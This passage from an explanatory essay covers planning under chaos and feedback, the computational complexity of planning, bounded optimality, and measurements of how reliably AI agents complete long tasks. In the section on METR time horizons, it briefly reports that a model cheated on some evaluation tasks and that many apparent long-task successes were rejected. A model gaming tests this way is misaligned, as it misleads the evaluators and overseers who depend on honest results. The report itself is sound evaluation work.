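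This method doesn't require the system's equations or a forecast beyond the next pass. Ott and colleagues tested it on the Hénon map, a standard pair of equations that produces chaos. Near the state they stabilised, a deviation grows by a factor of about 1.9 per step, so controlling it is much like controlling the doubling quantity. Later that year, experimenters used the method to switch a physical system between two cycles at will.

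Weaker pushes require a longer wait, because the system has to come closer to the cycle by itself before they can hold it there. According to Ott and colleagues' formula, reducing the pushes to a tenth of their strength makes the average wait on the Hénon map about 15 times as long. An occasional large disturbance can also knock the system off the cycle, and it then wanders until it comes close again.

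Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage because small pushes can move a chaotic system between many different cycles, whereas they barely change a system in a stable cycle. The planner can only choose among cycles the system already has, so the method can't produce every behaviour the planner might want.

It is much less certain whether anything similar could work on the weather. In *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025) simulated a tropical cyclone and tried to weaken it. Every hour, the controller received noisy measurements and ran 100 one-hour forecasts from slightly different starting states. It used the forecasts to work out where removing water vapour near the sea surface would most raise the pressure at the storm's centre. After 72 hours, the storm was weaker in five of the six versions of the test, but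 the version with the most narrowly targeted interventions failed.

The treated area could be less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier study of cooling the ocean. But the change needed was equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25 to 50%, and Sawada and colleagues don't claim this is practical. The controller forecast the storm with the same equations that generated it, so the study didn't test how it would cope with errors in the model.

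### Plans that need little prediction

Good pinball players mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table, where forecast errors grow about fivefold per bounce, instead of trying to control the ball there. AI Impacts says professionals catch the ball with a flipper, then aim for a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to the flippers. Because they aim again after each catch, errors from earlier shots don't build up. Some ramps release extra balls after repeated use, and AI Impacts guesses that designers do this to bring the chaos back.

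People can also change their surroundings to make them more predictable. A railway track removes the need to predict where a train will go, and a clamp on a factory line holds each part in the same place for a robot. A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but shaking its pivot up and down fast enough keeps it upright, even if nobody measures its position.

A contingency plan sets out responses to several possible events, and the planner chooses a response when one of them happens. A hospital with a backup generator doesn't have to predict when the power will fail, though it must estimate how long a failure might last. Such plans work best when there are few important possibilities, or when many of them call for the same response. Ten yes-or-no events can turn out in 1,024 ways. A plan also has no response to an event that nobody thought of.

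Keeping options open can help even when the planner doesn't know exactly what might go wrong. Suppose a robot can enter a corridor with one door, which will open with probability 0.7, or a hall with two doors that it can try in turn. If each door in the hall opens with probability 0.6, independently of the other, the robot gets through with probability 1 − 0.4² = 0.84. The hall is the better choice as long as each of its doors has more than about a 0.45 probability of opening, so a rough estimate of that probability is enough. But if one fault could jam both doors, the second door might not improve the robot's chances.

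*Partial control of chaos* (2018) describes a mathematical version of this idea. In one example, a simplified model of a moving fluid behaves chaotically for a while and then settles permanently into one of two steady rotations. To prevent this, a controller tries to keep the system inside a "safe set", a group of states from which a small correction can always return the system to the group despite noise. The controller has to know which states are safe, but it doesn't have to choose a path through them or predict which ones the system will visit. If the corrections are too weak, no safe set exists.

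### When feedback is not enough

Feedback can correct a mistake only if the planner notices it while recovery is still possible. Once a pinball is falling between the flippers, the player can see the problem but can't save the ball. Likewise, a Sokoban player can't retrieve a box after pushing it into a corner. Before an irreversible step, the planner needs a forecast good enough to show whether the step will leave it stuck. If each step carries a 1% risk of an irreversible mistake, a plan of 100 steps avoids them all only 37% of the time. To raise this to 90%, the planner has to cut the risk to about 0.1% per step.

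When measurements arrive late, a controller has to estimate the current value of what it controls. Suppose measurements of the doubling quantity arrive one step late and the controller treats them as current. If it subtracts twice the old value at each step, the quantity swings back and forth, and the swings grow by about 40% per step. Subtracting any other fixed multiple of the old value also fails to stabilize the quantity. The controller has to calculate the current value from the old measurement and the corrections it has made since. Even if it does this perfectly, its control gets worse as the delay grows.

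| Delay | Largest deviation from zero |
|---|---|
| None | 0.003 |
| 1 step | 0.007 |
| 3 steps | 0.031 |
| 5 steps | 0.127 |
| 10 steps | 4.1 |

Fast chaotic systems cause the same difficulty, because they can change before anyone has measured them and worked out a push. *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) adapts the method of Ott and colleagues to such systems by calculating each push one or more cycles ahead.

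Missing observations have a similar effect, but the length of a gap is unpredictable. Suppose each measurement of the doubling quantity has a 30% chance of getting lost. At any given step, the chance that the last ten are all missing is about 1 in 170,000, and the quantity can then be about 4 away from zero. Each further loss in a row multiplies the probability by 0.3 but doubles the possible deviation. *The necessity and sufficiency of anytime capacity for stabilization* proves that when a controller depends on a channel that can't guarantee delivery, the probability of a deviation larger than m can fall no faster than some power of m. Very large deviations are therefore much more likely than under a bell curve. Kostina and colleagues show that their controller tolerates the loss of a small fraction of messages, but only in the sense that deviations stay limited on average. To keep correcting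 during a gap, a controller would need forecasts of the disturbances.

A controller with weak actuators (the devices that carry out its actions) may have to act before a problem appears. Suppose it can correct the doubling quantity by at most 0.1 per step. Once the quantity passes about 0.1, it grows by more at each step than the controller can subtract. If an unpredicted shock of 0.25 arrives, the quantity jumps to 0.25, then 0.4, then 0.7, even with the largest corrections. A controller that predicts the shock can first move the quantity to −0.05. It then applies its full correction as the shock arrives, which leaves the quantity at 2 × (−0.05) − 0.1 + 0.25 = 0.05, and one more correction brings it back to zero.

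*Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) found the same trade-off in Lorenz's 1963 equations, whose solutions loop irregularly around two "wings". The controller kept the system on one wing, but it needed larger pushes when it planned less far ahead, because an early push has more time to grow.

Actuators can also be too local. Sawada (2026), in *Regional Chaos Synchronization towards controlling high-dimensional open environmental systems*, considers a controller that can act only within one region of a large chaotic system and tries to make that region follow a chosen path. Differences from this path keep growing outside the region and spread into it. The controller can keep the difference inside below its starting size for a time of about

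T ≈ (1/λ) ln[(γ + λ) d_in / (b d_out)]

Here λ is the growth rate of differences outside the region, γ is the rate at which the controller reduces them inside, and b is the strength of the influence from outside. The starting differences inside and outside are d_in and d_out. If γ is already much larger than λ, making the control ten times as strong adds only about 2.3/λ to the time, just as tenfold better measurements add 2.3 Lyapunov times to a forecast. In Sawada's simulations, actuators across the whole system could hold it on the chosen path if they were strong enough and close enough together, but the same actuators worked only briefly when placed only in the target region. The controller did better when the chosen path differed from the natural one mainly inside the region. Picking such a path requires forecasting what would happen without intervention.

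Some goals allow only one attempt, so the planner can't learn from failure and try again. A method that works 80% of the time has a 99.2% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts, but a planner with one attempt needs a method that works 99.2% of the time to be equally safe. Feedback may still help during a single attempt if the planner can make corrections along the way, as a spacecraft does when it adjusts its course while landing. Rehearsals and simulations can make up for some of the missing attempts, but only to the extent that they match the conditions of the real one.

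## How much computation does planning take, and how do bounded planners manage?

Feedback can correct a planner's mistakes, but the planner still has to choose each action in time. Checking a single plan often takes little computation, since simulating twelve steps takes twelve predictions, but finding a good plan can take much more. With ten possible actions at each step, there are 10¹² sequences of twelve actions, and a computer that checks a million sequences per second would need more than eleven days to try them all. For 24 steps, it would need about 32 billion years. A bounded planner, meaning one with limited computing time, memory and information, needs a way to find good plans without trying every sequence.

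### How hard planning can get

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the resources needed to solve them grow with the size of the problem. Three classes matter here.

- P contains the problems that some algorithm always solves in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size.
- NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one takes longer.
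- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems, and that PSPACE-complete problems are even harder.

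The best-known result about planning concerns STRIPS, a planning language from 1971. A state in STRIPS is a list of facts that are true or false, and each action has preconditions and effects. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that it is PSPACE-complete to determine whether a problem has any solution at all. Thirty facts already allow about a billion states, and a plan may have to pass through a large share of them. A planner can still answer the question with little memory. To find out whether a plan of at most N steps leads from one state to another, it can use this procedure:

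1. If N is 1, check whether the states are the same or a single action connects them.
2. Otherwise, go through every possible halfway state and apply the procedure to each half of the journey.

Each round halves the number of steps, N, so even for a billion-step plan, the planner has to remember only about 30 halfway states at once. But it may have to try a billion halfway states in every round, so the search can take an enormous amount of time.

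Bylander showed that planning is as hard as any problem in PSPACE by translating computer programs into planning problems. Each action simulates one step of the program, and the goal is for the program to accept its input. A fast planner for all STRIPS problems could therefore quickly solve every problem in PSPACE.

Simpler actions don't make planning much easier. The problem stays PSPACE-complete even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects, and it is still NP-complete if actions can never make a fact false. Bylander found three kinds of planning problem that a planner can always solve in polynomial time, but only one of them looked easy for means-ends analysis, the method of the General Problem Solver. In that kind, actions have no preconditions, so the planner never needs a subgoal. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS$_{1}^{1}$* (2026),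 nobody knows the exact complexity when every action has one precondition and one effect.

### Planning with uncertain results

In STRIPS, the result of each action is certain. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) studied planning when results depend on chance in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. If the agent always sees the full state, a planner can find the best policy in time polynomial in the number of states, but thirty yes-or-no facts give about a billion states.

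If the agent sees only part of the state, planning a limited number of steps becomes PSPACE-complete. The best action can then depend on everything the agent has observed so far. With one yes-or-no observation per step, there are more than a billion possible histories after 30 steps. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis also found that an agent probably couldn't carry out the best policy efficiently, even with unlimited time to prepare beforehand. An agent that observes nothing may do worse, but its planning problem is only NP-complete, because its plan is a single list of actions that a computer can quickly check.

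Planning remains hard even if we accept a slightly worse policy. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* shows that, for several versions of the problem, efficient algorithms probably can't guarantee a policy within any fixed factor of the best one.

Even evaluating a policy exactly can be hard when the agent sees only part of the state. *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* shows that calculating the expected reward of a policy with a short description is complete for PP, a class between NP and PSPACE. But an estimate is usually enough for a planner. If it simulates a policy 10,000 times and counts the successes, its estimate of the success rate will usually be within one percentage point.

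If the number of steps is unlimited, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer every case correctly, however long it runs. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, proved this for the question of whether any plan's probability of success exceeds a given threshold. They extended the result to discounted rewards and to approximate versions of the problem. With discounted rewards, however, a planner can get close to the best value by ignoring the distant future. If the discount factor is 0.95 and rewards are between 0 and 1, everything after the first 200 steps adds less than 0.001 to a total of up to 20. The exact question of whether the best value is above or below a threshold remains undecidable.

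### Sampling the future

A planner doesn't have to consider every state if it only needs a good action for the present one. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (2001), in *A Sparse Sampling Algorithm for Near-Optimal Planning in Large Markov Decision Processes*, designed a planner that needs only a simulator:

1. From the present state, simulate each action C times.
2. From each resulting state, simulate each action C times again, and continue like this for H steps.
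3. Work backwards through the resulting tree. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted average value of its C results, and the value of a state is that of its best action.
4. Take the action with the highest value.

The planner uses only the average value of what could happen next, and C samples estimate that well even if they represent the full range of outcomes poorly. The running time therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, even if there are infinitely many. But with k actions and H steps, the tree has about (kC)^H branches. For five actions and ten samples of each, that is about 6 million branches for 4 steps and 2 × 10²⁰ for 12.

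Kearns and colleagues proved that the exponential growth with the horizon is unavoidable without further assumptions. If only one of the 10¹² sequences earns a reward and no earlier step gives a clue to it, a planner that has only a simulator must try about half of them on average. The settings that guarantee a near-optimal planner in their proof are also far too large for practical use. With five actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1 out of 10, the planner must look 79 steps ahead and take about 57 billion samples of each action.

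### AIXI and its time-limited version

AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment, is much further out of reach. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that no program can arrive at AIXI's choices, even by revising its answers until they settle, at least for the usual definition with an infinite horizon. One obstacle is that two actions may have exactly the same value, and no amount of computation may be enough to prove the tie. With a slightly different definition of value, a program that keeps revising its answers can eventually settle on near-optimal choices. If the agent already knows its environment and a computer can calculate the probabilities, near-optimal planning is fully computable. Near-optimal agents are therefore uncomputable because they have to predict an unknown world, rather than because they have to search over actions.

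Hutter also designed AIXItl, a version that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that choose an action within t steps of computation. Each program also outputs an estimate of the reward it will receive. AIXItl first searches through all mathematical proofs up to a certain length and keeps only the programs that are proven never to overestimate their own reward. To choose each action, it then runs all the remaining programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate.

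AIXItl takes on the order of 2^l · t computations per step, where l is the maximum program length in bits and t is the time limit for each program. With l = 100, which is enough for about thirteen characters of text, there are 10³⁰ possible programs. Running them one after another for a millisecond each would take about 4 × 10¹⁹ years, and the search for proofs beforehand typically takes even longer. AIXItl does at least as well as any program within its limits, but only as measured by the rewards that the programs can prove they will earn, so a program that acts well without being able to prove it may do better.

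### Why ordinary problems are easier

All these results concern the hardest cases. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) points out that many planning programs work well in practice even though STRIPS planning is PSPACE-complete. Bylander attributed this to their use of methods suited to particular kinds of problem. He expected research on general planning to turn into the study of many special-purpose methods, because a language restricted enough to guarantee fast planning could not express much of what a general planner needs to know.

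Lipovetzky and Geffner found a more general reason in *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*. Their search explores states in order of distance from the start, but at first it keeps only states that make some fact true for the first time. If this fails, it starts again and also keeps states that make a pair of facts true together for the first time. If that fails too, it adds combinations of three, and so on. A problem with 100 facts can have 2¹⁰⁰ states but has only 5,050 single facts and pairs, so the second search keeps at most about 5,050 states.

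The method solved 91% of 37,921 single-goal problems taken from planning competitions, compared with 23% for ordinary breadth-first search, even though both methods use the goal only to recognise when they have reached it. More than half the problems came from one kind of puzzle, which makes the totals less informative. But averaged over all 37 kinds, less than 12% of problems needed combinations of more than two facts. So at least in problems that people devise to test planners, reaching one goal is usually easy, and much of the difficulty comes from having to reach several goals together.

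### Dividing a plan into subgoals

Suppose a planner knows three states that a good twelve-step plan passes through, one after every third action. It can then search for four three-step plans, each with 10³ possible sequences, so it has to check 4 × 10³ sequences instead of 10¹². If the three known states all come within the first three steps, the remaining nine steps still have 10⁹ possible sequences.

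*Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* gives conditions under which dividing a problem in this way makes the search grow only in proportion to the length of the solution. A 120-step plan with a suitable subgoal every three steps would require checking 40,000 sequences.

The planner may be able to find the subgoals itself. Suppose it has a list of 50 states that might be useful, but doesn't know which three to use or in what order. It can look for three-step routes from the start to each state, between each pair of states in both directions, and from each state to the goal. That takes 2,550 searches, covering 2.55 million sequences. It is then easy to find the best way to join the routes. But if the list leaves out a state that every good route needs, the planner will fail or find a worse plan.

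Subgoals can also interfere with each other. Bylander describes a standard example called the Sussman anomaly. Block C is on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. The planner must put A on B and B on C, moving one block at a time.

If the planner starts with "A on B", it moves C to the table and puts A on B. It then has to take A off again, because it can't move B with another block on top. If it starts with "B on C", it puts B on C, but A is still at the bottom of the pile and the planner has to take the pile apart. The best plan moves C to the table, then B onto C, then A onto B. It starts on one goal, completes the other and returns to the first.

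Moving C to the table would have been a good first subgoal, but it isn't part of the goal, so the planner has to discover it. A bad choice in the blocks example adds only a few moves, but in other problems, achieving one goal can make another impossible.

Lipovetzky and Geffner also tested a planner that achieves goals one at a time, in whatever order its search reaches them. It checks whether each goal it achieves would have to be undone later, though this check can't detect every dead end. The planner solved all 50 block-stacking problems and 19 of 20 problems based on the card game FreeCell. But it solved none of 20 problems in which robots paint a floor and can't cross painted tiles, even though each goal in those problems was easy to reach by itself.

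### Heuristics and learned values

A planner can often avoid such mistakes by guiding its search with a heuristic, an estimate of how far each state is from the whole goal. One common method solves an easier version of the problem in which actions never make a fact false. When a block moves, for example, it also counts as still being in its old place. The number of actions needed to solve the easier version is the estimate for the real problem.

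In the Sussman anomaly, the estimate is two further actions after moving C to the table, and three after either of the other possible first moves. Once C is on the table, putting B on C reduces the estimate to one, but putting A on B leaves it at two, because the planner would have to uncover B again. A planner that always makes the move with the lowest estimate therefore finds the three-step plan without searching further ahead.

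The estimate itself takes computation. Finding the shortest plan in the easier world is NP-complete in general, so planners use approximations, which can lead them in the wrong direction. Lipovetzky and Geffner's search, which doesn't estimate the distance to the goal, solved almost as many of the single-goal problems as a search guided by a heuristic of this kind.

A planner can also learn its estimates from experience. If it knew the exact value of every state, it could simulate each of its ten actions once at each step and choose the best, which would take 120 predictions for the twelve-step plan. The chess network trained by Ruoss and colleagues comes close to this.

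A network like this stores the results of earlier computation. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, calls such results work-reducing information. Other examples include tables of chess endgames and software libraries. A short rule can save work too. One example is a row of cells, each holding 0 or 1, in which every cell changes at each step to 0 if it matches its right-hand neighbour and to 1 if it doesn't. Working out one cell's value after 1,024 steps by simulating only the cells that affect it takes 524,800 updates. But most of the influences cancel out, so the value depends only on the starting values of that cell and the one 1,024 places to its right.

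### Planning at several time scales

People planning a trip usually choose a train before working out how to walk to the station. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) applies this idea to robots that plan from camera images, using two learned world models. One predicts the effects of individual movements, and the other predicts the result of a sequence of movements, represented by a few numbers called a macro-action.

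The upper planner searches for a short sequence of macro-actions that leads to an image of the goal. The first state it predicts becomes a subgoal for the lower planner, which searches for the individual movements. Both plan again as new images arrive. The planner produces its own subgoals, whereas an expert supplied them in the experiments by Alrasheed and colleagues.

The table compares success rates with one and two levels of planning.

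| Task | One level | Two levels |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up and placing a cup (real robot) | 0% | 70% |
| Picking up and placing a box (real robot) | 0% | 60% |
| Opening and closing drawers (real robot) | 30% | 70% |
| Pushing an object to a target, 25 steps away | 84% | 89% |
| Pushing an object to a target, 50 steps away | 55% | 78% |
| Pushing an object to a target, 75 steps away | 17% | 61% |
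| Finding the way through hard mazes | 44% | 83% |

The single-level planner failed with the cup and the box because the arm first had to move away from its final position. With two levels, the upper planner can plan beyond that first move. In the simulated tasks, two-level planning also needed as little as a third of the computation.

The second level reduces search, and it also reduces error in longer predictions. Predicting two seconds ahead takes up to 16 predictions with the lower model and only one with the upper model. The lower model was more accurate for up to about a second, and the upper model beyond about a second and a half. The upper planner also relied on compact macro-actions. When it had to search over full lists of individual movements instead, success in the hard mazes fell from 83% to 37%.

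Planning at two levels still doesn't make long plans reliable. Success at pushing the object fell from 89% to 61% when the target was farther away, and every method in the comparison did worse on longer tasks. On the real robot, many failures were near misses, perhaps because the upper planner's subgoals left out details the lower planner needed.

### When should a planner stop thinking?

A bounded planner has to stop at some point and act, however good its methods are. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people usually satisfice, which means they set a standard and take the first option that meets it rather than look for the best one.

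Suppose a planner can generate plans whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If it satisfices, accepting the first plan that scores at least 0.9, it examines ten plans on average and gets an average quality of 0.95. If it always examined exactly ten and took the best, the average would be 0.91. Satisficing does better here because it stops as soon as it finds a good enough plan and keeps searching until then. But the number of plans it examines varies, and about one search in a hundred takes more than 44.

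If a satisficing planner evaluates plans correctly, any plan it accepts is good enough by its own standard, but such a plan may not exist. Simon suggested that people lower their standards when a search goes badly and raise them when it goes well. This adjustment explains how a search can end, but neither it nor satisficing itself determines what the standard should be.

### Putting a price on computation

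Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, gives a way to set the standard. A planner should continue thinking as long as the expected improvement in its plan is worth more than the time it takes. If its best plan so far has quality b, examining one more improves it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. If each examination costs c, the planner should stop once

b ≥ 1 − √(2c)

For c = 0.005 this gives a standard of 0.9, so the satisficing planner in the example was already using the best standard. If c were a hundredth as large, the standard would rise to 0.99 and the planner would examine 100 plans on average.

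This calculation works because the planner knows how good the next plan is likely to be and what its time is worth. A real planner has to estimate both. It also can't always judge computations one at a time. Suppose one plan has an estimated value of 0.6 and another 0.5, and each further computation can change an estimate by at most 0.04. Each computation looks worthless on its own because it can't change the planner's choice, but three together could change it.

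Metareasoning takes time as well. A planner that calculates whether to think further could first calculate whether that calculation is worthwhile, and so on without end. In practice it has to stop at some level and follow a fixed rule, such as thinking longer when the best two options seem about equally good.

### Judging the whole program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoided this regress in 1995 by judging programs instead of individual decisions. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that runs on the same machine would achieve a higher expected utility in the same environments:

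best program = argmax V(l, M, E)

Here l is any program that can run on machine M, E is the set of environments with their probabilities, and V is the expected utility of running the program on M in those environments. Time spent on metareasoning doesn't need to be counted separately, because any delay it causes already lowers V.

Suppose a robot has 30 seconds to get through a closing door. One program finds a working route 99% of the time but takes a minute, and another finds one 90% of the time and takes a second. The second program is better on this machine, but the first would be better on a machine ten times as fast. There may be no program the machine can run that behaves like a perfectly rational agent, which always takes the best action at once. But if the machine can hold only finitely many programs, at least one of them is bounded optimal, meaning that no other program does better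 on that machine.

The definition gives no method for finding this program. The search could be far harder than the original planning problem, although a designer might do it once, before the machine has to act. The designer also has to know which environments the machine will face and how likely each is. Russell and Subramanian constructed such programs for limited tasks, such as sorting mail against deadlines.

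They also proposed a weaker standard, under which a program only has to match the best one when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor. This makes it easier to build complex systems from simpler parts. But the guarantee is useful only if the factor is small, unlike AIXItl's constant factor of 2^l.

### Computation saved for later

Bounded optimality applies to one machine with a fixed speed. Sunehag instead compares what a system can achieve on a task with different amounts of computation, which Sunehag calls the system's grasp of the task. If one program solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and another in 40%, and both can check their answers, the first needs 22 attempts to reach a 90% chance of success, more than four times the 5 attempts the second needs.

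Information can replace computation. If a planner has to find a 20-bit code by trial and error, each bit it learns halves the number of possible codes, so learning ten bits cuts the maximum number of attempts from about a million to 1,024. A good subgoal helps in a similar way by ruling out most of the action sequences the planner would otherwise have to check.

A planner with limited computation therefore also has to decide what to prepare in advance. If a map takes a million units of work to build and saves 50,000 on every journey, 20 journeys save as much work as building it took. But if the roads change after ten journeys, building the map took 500,000 more units than it saved.

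Sunehag describes a procedure that tries every short program as a possible shortcut and keeps the one that minimises total work on a set of practice tasks. A slow but certain method runs alongside each candidate, so the procedure always finishes and every answer is correct. On the practice tasks, the chosen program needs no more work than the slow method alone. This guarantee doesn't cover other tasks, where the shortcut may save no work, so the planner has to predict which problems it will face in order to choose well.

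## How reliably do today's AI systems carry out long plans?

A language model predicts the next piece of text. Developers turn one into an agent by adding software that runs the model's commands and feeds the results back to it, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. These agents predict imperfectly and have limited computing time, so their record on long tasks is a practical test of how far a planner with those limits can get.

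### Multiplying the chances

If an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. When p = 0.99, that probability is 0.90 for 10 steps, 0.37 for 100 and 0.00004 for 1,000.

In talks in 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that the current kind of language model is doomed. He reasoned that if each token (a word or part of a word) has probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He thought this exponential decline could not be fixed without a major redesign. The overlap between a world model's step-by-step predictions and the real future shrinks in the same way.

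The formula assumes that mistakes are independent. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on nine tasks out of ten but gets a tenth of the steps wrong on the remaining one. It still gets 99% of steps right on average, but it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks instead of the 37% the formula gives.

It also assumes that mistakes are permanent. If the agent finds and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, only 0.1% of its steps leave a lasting mistake, and it completes 100 steps with probability 0.90. A programming agent often has the chance to make such repairs, because a failed test shows that something is wrong. But with the same rate of repair, the probability falls to 0.37 again at 1,000 steps.

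### Measuring tasks by human working time

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures how performance changes as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
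3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. The 80% time horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. An agent with a two-hour horizon is typically several times faster than a person on the tasks it completes.

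When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the best model had a 50% horizon of about an hour, and the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which compiles METR's data, gives a shorter doubling time of about 129 days since 2023. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a January 2026 forecast that the horizon would probably reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR had estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra considered the forecast much too low.

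The most recent model with a published estimate in Metavert's compilation is an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Its 50% horizon was about 17 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The interval is wide because only 5 of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in the suite that take at least eight hours, and had estimated the rest.

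Cheating has also made time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures robust. In an earlier review of several models, it rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

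The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

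The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an AI. Fithian (2026) analysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

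### Is the failure rate constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that METR's results might follow a simple rule, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, just as pⁿ falls with the number of steps. In terms of the 50% horizon T₅₀, the chance of completing a task of length t is

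P(success) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person about ten minutes or less.

Ord found that this rule fitted METR's early data fairly well. Metavert's figures for later models provide a further test. The last column shows the 80% horizon that Ord's rule predicts from the 50% horizon.

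| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% horizon by Ord's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 0.8 hours | 1.6 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 1.2 hours | 3.9 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 1.5 hours | 2.1 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 0.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 hours |

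All six models have a shorter 80% horizon than a constant failure rate would predict, which means they do better on long tasks than their failures on short ones would suggest. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. With a constant failure rate, that would imply a 50% horizon of 3.6 hours, less than a third of METR's estimate. The evidence is against a constant failure rate, though the uncertainties are large. For four of the six models, the prediction lies within the 95% interval for the 80% horizon, and the six results aren't independent because the models attempted the same tasks.

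One reason is that agents tend to succeed or fail consistently on a given task. METR tested an agent based on GPT-5, a model from August 2025, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at the same task would have all had the same result only about 3% of the time.

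Retrying a failed plan helps only if failures are partly due to luck. Without a different approach, the GPT-5 agent could not have scored above about two thirds on these tasks, however often it tried.

### Following a plan that someone else supplies

An agent can fail because it chose a bad plan or because it carried out a good one badly. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated the second kind of failure in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave language models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn, the model received one or more words from the list and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. The task requires no planning and no knowledge beyond simple arithmetic.

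If each step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s is

H = ln s / ln p

For s = 0.5, the formula gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point, which would hardly show on a test of single steps, lets the system complete a task ten times as long. Going from 80% to 81% accuracy adds only about a fifth of a step.

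In the experiments, models that were almost perfect on the first step became less accurate at each step as the task went on, though larger models kept going for longer. Part of the decline came from what the researchers call self-conditioning. When they filled the record of earlier turns with wrong totals, the models made more new mistakes. Making the models larger did not solve this problem, but letting them reason in writing before each answer did. With such reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

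Meyerson and colleagues (2025) went much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, as follows:

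1. Ask for one move at a time. Each request contains only the present position, the previous move and a rule for working out the next one, so old mistakes can't influence new answers.
2. Discard answers that are unusually long or in the wrong format, because these are more often wrong.
3. Keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, and make that move.

If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes agree with one another, the correct move wins with probability

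1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being correct and a lead of one vote is enough to choose a move, the first answer is always accepted, and the chance of a million correct moves is effectively zero. Requiring a lead of three votes raises that chance to 34%, and a lead of four raises it to 99%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly more votes per step. GPT-4.1 mini was wrong on well under 1% of the moves, and a lead of three votes was enough to complete the puzzle without a mistake.

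An unreliable predictor can therefore carry out an extremely long plan. But voting works only if the correct answer is the most common one at every step. If the model picks a particular wrong move 60% of the time and the correct one otherwise, the correct move is chosen 40% of the time without voting and 23% of the time when a move needs a three-vote lead. A single such position could ruin the solution. The experiment also gave the model the solution method and an exact description of each position, and only the program moved the disks.

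### Finding the plan

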